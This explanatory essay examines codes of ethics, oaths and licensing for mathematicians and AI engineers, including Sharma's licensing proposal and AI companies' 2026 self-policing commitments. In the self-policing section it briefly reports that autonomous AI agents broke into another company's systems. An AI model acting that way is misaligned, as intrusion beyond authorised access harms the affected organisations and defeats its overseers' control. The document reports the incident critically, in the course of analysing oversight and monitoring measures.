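Finally, the societies should investigate complaints of unethical behaviour and publish their findings when they prove an allegation. These findings would have no legal force, but the threat of bad publicity might deter people. This step would be the hardest to carry out fairly, because a society would often need evidence that only an employer holds, and it could damage the career of someone who had never joined it or agreed to its rules.

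### A survey of what mathematicians would accept

Tractenberg, Piercey and Buell (2024), in *Defining “Ethical Mathematical Practice” Through Engagement with Discipline-Adjacent Practice Standards*, have come closest to drafting a code of this kind. They collected more than 100 items from the codes of the American Statistical Association, the ACM, the American Mathematical Society and the Mathematical Association of America. At an online meeting in 2021, about 50 people considered which items were relevant to mathematics and suggested others. Tractenberg and her colleagues then cut the list to 52 items and circulated a survey through the mailing lists and message boards of American mathematical societies. Respondents answered yes to an item if they considered it an ethical obligation.

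The survey drew 142 responses, and 41 of the 52 items each had the support of at least 75% of respondents. Everyone agreed that mathematicians should disclose conflicts of interest. The least popular item, a duty to teach students and non-mathematicians to appreciate the practical value of mathematics, had 38.8% support. Tractenberg and colleagues removed it and two others, and merged or reworded several more, leaving 44. Of these, 11 apply only to people in roles such as supervisor or instructor. The published list repeats one item, so it contains 43 distinct items.

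This is useful evidence that some mathematicians would accept much broader duties than their societies' codes contain, but it does not show how many would. The respondents chose to take part, and all came from institutions in the United States. Tractenberg and colleagues also suspect that people who disliked the first few items stopped answering, which would make the later items look more popular than they were. They reply that the respondents largely agreed with one another and that very small groups had written the original codes. The second point is fair, but agreement among volunteers is weak evidence of what other mathematicians think.

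They also present the results as evidence against the idea that pure mathematicians have few ethical obligations, and cite Hersh as someone who held it. But Hersh's remark was only about research. Many of the items concern matters such as harassment, hiring and plagiarism, so he could have endorsed them without changing his mind.

The final list is weakest on the public interest. Tractenberg and colleagues left out 16 of the 29 items they took from the American Mathematical Society, mostly because these applied to very few people, such as journal editors. One of the 16 was the duty to disclose effects on public health, safety and welfare, so respondents never voted on it. The final list asks mathematicians to minimise harm and to treat all people as stakeholders. Müller and colleagues want a code to put the public good above an employer's wishes, but no item on the list does this.

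### What mathematical societies have done since

By late 2026, mathematical societies had not adopted an international code of ethics. None of the 15 resolutions in the International Mathematical Union's *Resolutions of the IMU General Assembly 2026* (2026) concerns such a code. They cover subjects such as the union's finances, its statutes, a new medal and obstacles to international collaboration.

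The union has, however, endorsed a narrower document with some of the same content. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) deals mainly with how AI is changing mathematical research, but it also asks mathematicians to evaluate the ethical consequences of their work and "if necessary withdraw from harmful work", which is close to what Davis wanted them to swear. It calls on mathematical organisations to help develop codes of professional practice for collaborations with industry. The union announced its support on 2 June, the day the declaration appeared (Sorger, *The IMU endorses the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, 2026), and more than 2,600 people have signed the declaration. The European Mathematical Society's executive committee declined to endorse it because mathematicians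 held a wide range of views and the committee wanted more attention to the opportunities AI might create (European Mathematical Society, *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, 2026). A general code would probably face similar disagreements.

The European Mathematical Society (2024) has adopted a very short code of ethics that commits it to respect, integrity, diversity and inclusivity but does not mention the public interest. By the definitions of Müller and colleagues, it is a code of conduct rather than a code of ethics. The American Mathematical Society revised its guidelines in January 2022, before the journal published their paper, and still warns that it "cannot enforce these guidelines". Müller and colleagues also examined two British codes, the Royal Statistical Society's from 2014 and the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications' from 2018. Chiodo still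 describes both in the same terms in 2026.

Individuals have made more progress on teaching than the societies have. Tractenberg and colleagues won US federal funding for a project in which 16 instructors are developing ethics material for undergraduate mathematics courses such as calculus and linear algebra. Chiodo has published the notes for his eight Cambridge lectures, which other universities could use as a syllabus. But his own course is optional, has no exam and is not an official part of any degree. In its guidelines, the American Mathematical Society asks departments to give graduate students access to training in subjects such as data analysis, finance and modelling, but does not mention training in ethics. Mission statements are harder to track because each institution writes its own. In October 2026, Chiodo repeated all four recommendations as steps mathematicians still need to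 take.

Neither the European Mathematical Society nor the American Mathematical Society has a complaints procedure designed for a loan applicant who believes that a credit-scoring model is unfair. Under the European society's *Procedures to raise and process complaints against the Code of Practice* (2025), an ethics committee considers complaints about mathematical publishing and conflicts of interest, but not direct disputes between mathematicians and their employers. Only people directly involved may complain, and the committee keeps cases confidential, whereas Müller and colleagues wanted societies to publish proven allegations. The American society seems to have become more cautious. In an earlier version of its guidelines, it told members that its ethics committee "may provide an avenue of redress" if a violation had injured them as mathematicians, but the current version no longer includes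 this offer.

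## What the argument implies for people who build AI systems

Müller and colleagues wrote mainly about mathematicians, but they thought that AI had much the same problems. Neither field is a profession, both have many different uses, and the people who do the work seldom meet those it affects. Still, AI researchers had produced far more ethical advice than mathematicians had. Müller and colleagues cite surveys that compared 22, 84 and 91 sets of AI guidelines. They also cite the research organisation AlgorithmWatch, which compiled an inventory of 173 documents and complained of "a lot of virtue signalling going on and few efforts of enforcement".

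The surveys found wide agreement on principles such as justice, transparency, human dignity and the avoidance of harm. These principles depend little on the details of AI, so Müller and colleagues think mathematicians can use them too. But the 173 AI guideline documents led to little enforcement, so the international code they propose is also unlikely to achieve much unless employers or societies act on it.

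AI practitioners already had an oath. In 2018 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni edited Lasagna's doctor's oath to fit AI, in response to a book introduced by two Microsoft executives, Brad Smith and Harry Shum. Müller and colleagues chose not to start from his version because a text already adapted to AI might have led them to overlook problems peculiar to mathematicians, whose field is broader and includes much of AI. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means they never tested whether an oath would suit AI practitioners better.

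### Employees who see the danger first

People who give their data to a social media company can reasonably expect it not to use the data against them. Müller and colleagues call such a company an "information fiduciary", a term from the legal scholar Jack Balkin, because it holds the data on trust. The mathematicians it employs also have duties, since they may notice ways to misuse the data that nobody else in the company has thought of. For example, they might realise that they could identify the people in a supposedly anonymous data set. Whether to tell the employer is then an ethical choice, and they must weigh the users' expectations against the ethics of the employer's project.

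Many AI engineers are in the same position. A responsible employer would use the warning to protect people better, but an unscrupulous one might take it as a suggestion to do what it warns against. Müller and colleagues do not explain what the employee should do if the employer goes ahead with a harmful project anyway.

Managers may respond to an objection by saying, "If you don't do it, then someone else will." Chiodo and Clifton (2019) give two replies in *The Importance of Ethics in Mathematics*. The first is that good mathematicians are scarce, so the manager may not find a replacement. The second is that the manager's sentence is logically equivalent to "If no one else does it, then you will", which they consider absurd. The second reply doesn't work. If someone else is certain to do the job, the equivalent sentence is also true, because the case where no one else does it never arises.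 The manager's argument therefore depends on how easily the employer can find a willing replacement.

### Sharma's proposal to license AI engineers

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, wants to change what a willing replacement could legally do. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) blames harmful AI on engineers who lack the skill to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to. Her first example is the rush to build tools for diagnosing Covid-19 and predicting its course, some of which were built, tested and deployed within four weeks. One review of 731 systems found only five that predicted adequately in studies with a low risk of bias. Another review of 62 found none fit for clinical use.

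Under her proposal, engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products. They would have to study at accredited universities and demonstrate competence. Independent organisations would write and update technical and ethical standards. Professional tribunals could penalise or suspend engineers who broke the rules, or revoke their licences, and people harmed by bad work could sue for malpractice.

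Sharma argues that this would let engineers refuse dangerous orders. A hospital cannot make doctors see twice as many patients if that would force them to give negligent care. Similarly, if the AI profession prohibited openly releasing highly capable models, Meta could not require its engineers to do so. Employers would probably pay for malpractice insurance, which would give them a financial reason not to give such orders. Sharma told Gosier in an October interview that engineers could then dissent "without having to resign" (*To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers*, 2026).

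A professional rule would give engineers a good reason to refuse, but it would not necessarily stop an employer from dismissing them. Its greater advantage is that any licensed replacement would have to follow the same rule. This is a better answer to the objection "if I don't do it, someone else will" than either of the answers Chiodo and Clifton give.

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai had already proposed professionalising AI development, with medicine as the template, when Sharma called professionalisation a "wholly overlooked" solution. In *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development and why we have to solve it* (2021), they argued that AI developers face a conflict between their own interests and society's. A developer who refuses questionable work may lose out personally, even though everyone would be better off if all developers refused.

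The idea has since reached a wider audience. Suskind (2025), a doctor who had just watched her son recite the medical oath, argued for an equivalent in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say*. David Evan Harris, a policy adviser, mentioned Sharma's proposal at a US Senate subcommittee hearing, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*.

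### Which objections licensing would answer

Licensing would deal with two of the main objections to an oath for mathematicians. A register would show who belonged to the profession, and a tribunal could discipline its members. Unlike Rittberg's voluntary oath, a licence would also apply to people who had no wish to join.

Settling who is responsible for a large team's work could help. Sharma describes the 1981 walkway collapse at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming that a colleague would catch any mistakes. He later argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part. The American Society of Civil Engineers rejected this and held that the engineer who puts their seal on the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma wants the same rule for whoever gives final approval to an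 AI product, making them responsible for everything from the choice of data to the testing.

This is a practical reply to the view that nobody in particular is to blame for what large systems do. But it works best for finished products with a clear moment of approval. Companies update AI systems after release, and a system can do damage during testing, before anyone has approved it.

AI engineering is a narrower occupation than mathematics, which Müller and colleagues think is too varied to become a profession soon. But Sharma herself describes AI as a scientific field rather than a single category of product, and she proposes separate standards for different uses, such as medicine. Someone would still have to decide whether a mathematician who designs a training method, or a manager who chooses the data, needs a licence. A licence limited to commercial products would also not cover academic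 researchers who release their work for free.

The legal scholar Bryan Choi doubts that courts should hold AI engineers to a professional standard yet, because the field is young and its members disagree about good practice. Sharma replies that these are reasons to professionalise, since a profession would force engineers to develop standards. Malpractice law also leaves room for disagreement, since an engineer may hold a minority opinion as long as it has responsible support in the field.

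This flexibility has a drawback. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury may decide that a whole industry has been careless. In a malpractice case, the court relies on expert witnesses to establish the profession's customary practice. Sharma likes this rule because it protects careful engineers from juries that don't understand the work. But if most engineers failed to check their assumptions, an engineer could defend the same failure as customary practice. The duty of care that Müller and colleagues apply to mathematicians is stricter here, because it depends on what someone could reasonably have foreseen. Sharma expects the threat of malpractice claims to improve professional standards, and her proposal would protect the public only if that happened.

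Licensing would help much less with the other two objections, that mathematical work affects many people with different interests and that those people may disagree about what counts as harm. Sharma says engineers should put the public first, but the public includes both the lender and the loan applicant. She notes that American courts now let certain third parties sue professionals, such as accountants, for financial losses. A similar rule might help an applicant, but the applicant would still have to prove malpractice. The invented model in the credit-scoring example estimated every risk correctly and still led the lender to reject 90 people who would have repaid.

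A professional body would also have to choose between rival definitions of fairness. Müller and colleagues point out that a system can treat similar individuals alike and still produce unfair results between groups, and vice versa. The computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth are optimistic that mathematicians can make fairness precise, as they have done for privacy, and estimate that the study of fairness is about 15 years behind that of privacy. The philosopher Martin Peterson calls this naive, because philosophers have disagreed about fairness for centuries. If he is right, better training will not produce an agreed answer. A profession could still require its members to follow one rule, but its members would then be making a political decision on behalf of everyone else.

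Sharma's example has the same difficulty. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had run tens of thousands of facial recognition searches, but only 5% of the 200 agents with access had completed training that reduces false identifications. She suggests that socially conscious engineers might refuse to build such systems until conditions improve. Some engineers would agree, while others might reasonably think the searches help catch dangerous people and the FBI should simply train its agents.

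Professions can also use licences to keep out competitors. Sharma acknowledges this danger, but says even the harshest critics accept licensing where work needs great expertise, customers cannot judge its quality and mistakes affect society. AI fits that description. The critics' concession shows that licensing may be justified, but not that a particular board would avoid using it to protect its own members.

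It is also unclear how AI engineering would become a profession. Actuaries had a legislature willing to regulate them after insurers failed. Sharma told Gosier that professionalisation was "not a quick fix", and that engineers first needed places to meet, share information and learn from one another. Chiodo similarly wants mathematicians to build an ethical culture before they write an oath. The main difference is that Sharma's goal is a compulsory licence, while Chiodo's is an oath that mathematicians would by then find natural.

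### The companies' promise to police themselves

O'Neil had objected that an oath for data scientists would leave companies free to decide what to build. In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies made promises about their companies instead. They met President Trump after a series of incidents, including one in which OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into Hugging Face, another technology company. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), Trump and the leaders of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely".

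The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended) during training and deployment. This includes looking for dangers involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and making sure that models do not break into computer systems. Each company also promised to give an internal team the power to check that these controls work.

These commitments are more specific than most of the oaths in the 2022 survey. They also apply to organisations that have the money and authority to carry them out, whereas a single engineer cannot set up monitoring for a whole company. But the internal team works for the company it is checking, so its members could face the conflict that Strümke and her colleagues described. Sharma's licence would give them an outside standard to cite and a profession to report to. The two approaches could therefore support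 each other, with companies paying for the controls and engineers answering to someone outside the company if they approve bad ones.

Neither a slowdown nor licensing would work well in one country alone. Sharma thinks American companies will not slow down unless competitors abroad do the same, because Chinese developers are producing comparably powerful models. An American licensing board could not discipline an engineer in another country.

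### Ten stages of questions

Chiodo and Müller have meanwhile tried to give practitioners guidance they can use without waiting for a profession to form. Their *Manifesto for the Responsible Development of Mathematical Works* (2023) divides a project into ten stages, called pillars, and lists questions for each. It is for managers as well as the people doing the mathematics.

They prefer this to a list of desirable outcomes. Chiodo compares such a list to giving a mathematician a differential equation and explaining that a solution is any function that satisfies it. This is correct but does not help anyone find the function. Similarly, a team that has agreed to build a "fair" system still has to decide what data to collect.

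The following table gives a shortened version of some questions from each stage.

| Stage | Examples of what a team should ask |
|---|---|
| 1. Deciding whether to begin | Should we build this at all, and who would gain or lose? |
| 2. Perspectives | What knowledge and experience does our team lack? |
| 3. Handling data | Did people agree to this use of their data? |
| 4. Drawing conclusions from data | Do we know the common biases in this kind of data? |
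| 5. Turning the problem into mathematics | What are we optimising, and what have we left out? |
| 6. Communication and records | Are we listening to experts on the subject? |
| 7. Testing and feedback | How would we find out that the model was wrong? |
| 8. Explanation and safety | Who will watch the product after its release? |
| 9. Politics | Whom might we hurt by replacing what exists now? |
| 10. Emergencies | What will we do besides more mathematics if this fails? |

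The sixth stage would have helped the modellers who did not ask anyone how care homes worked. The seventh deals with a less obvious problem, which Chiodo and Clifton illustrate with predictions about crime. Suppose a model predicts that a defendant will commit a serious offence within 24 months, and the prediction affects how the courts handle the case. If the defendant then receives a 25-month prison sentence, nobody can check whether the prediction was right. A team that considered this before releasing the model could warn the courts, or decide that the model was unsuitable for the purpose.

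Questions are easier to apply to a new technology than fixed rules, and they give employees a routine chance to raise concerns. But they are also easy to answer badly. For example, a company could ask who would lose from a credit-scoring model, write down "some applicants" and carry on. The eighth stage includes the question of whether staff can report problems without retribution, but only the employer can guarantee this.

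In the published version, Chiodo and Müller (2025) describe the manifesto as the result of nine years' work and its ideas as "tried-and-tested" in universities and industry. Such use is weaker evidence than a comparison between projects that used the manifesto and similar ones that did not. McNamara and her colleagues found that a code of ethics made no significant difference to developers' answers, so a similar experiment with the manifesto's questions would be worth running. The questions might have more effect than the code because a team would meet them during its work. If they did, Sharma's proposed profession could build its technical standards around them.

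### When to withhold a discovery

Müller and colleagues exempt results that could endanger critical systems from the promise to share knowledge. For these they suggest what computer scientists call responsible disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a weakness first tells the people who can fix it, gives them time to do so and publishes the details later, if at all. Müller and colleagues say others have suggested the same practice for AI. They also cite the American Mathematical Society, which accepts that publication must sometimes give way to security but tells mathematicians to "resist excessive secrecy demands" from governments and private institutions.

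Chiodo and Clifton asked many mathematicians what they would do if they discovered a fast way to factor large numbers. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, relies on this being difficult. It is easy to multiply 53 by 61 to get 3,233, but finding those factors from 3,233 takes longer, and for numbers hundreds of digits long it is impractical with known methods on ordinary computers. A typical respondent would have published the discovery online immediately. When Chiodo and Clifton asked about the consequences for internet commerce, one replied, "Well, it's their fault for using RSA. It's not my problem."

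The sample was too informal to measure how common this attitude is. The reply is a poor argument anyway, because most people who rely on RSA when they shop online did not choose it and cannot replace it. But responsible disclosure would be harder than for an ordinary software fault. No single company could repair every system that uses RSA, and the discoverer would need to tell many people without letting the method leak.

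Chiodo extends the principle to powerful AI tools. In his view, developers who do nothing harmful themselves must still consider who they are giving these tools to.

Both concerns would apply if an AI system made a discovery like fast factoring. Suppose two AI companies, while testing unreleased models, each find a weakness in some of the encryption that protects online payments. They first tell their own government, then announce that the weakness exists without naming the affected algorithms or publishing their methods.

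Müller and colleagues do not discuss a case like this, but the exception in their paper would fit the companies' decision much better than it fits the replies that Chiodo and Clifton heard. Secrecy would give the owners of vulnerable systems time to repair them before attackers learned the method. It would also make the announcement hard for outsiders to check.

The exception does not settle whom the companies should tell or when. They would have chosen whom to tell first, although people in every country use the encryption. System owners they had not told privately would not know which algorithms to replace. If two companies had found the weakness independently, others might soon find it too, so a long delay could leave people exposed without their knowing it. Engineers who had promised to share knowledge responsibly would still not know how long to wait. A professional body could set a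 deadline in advance, as many security researchers already do for software faults, but it would need to decide what to do if the owners of important systems missed it.
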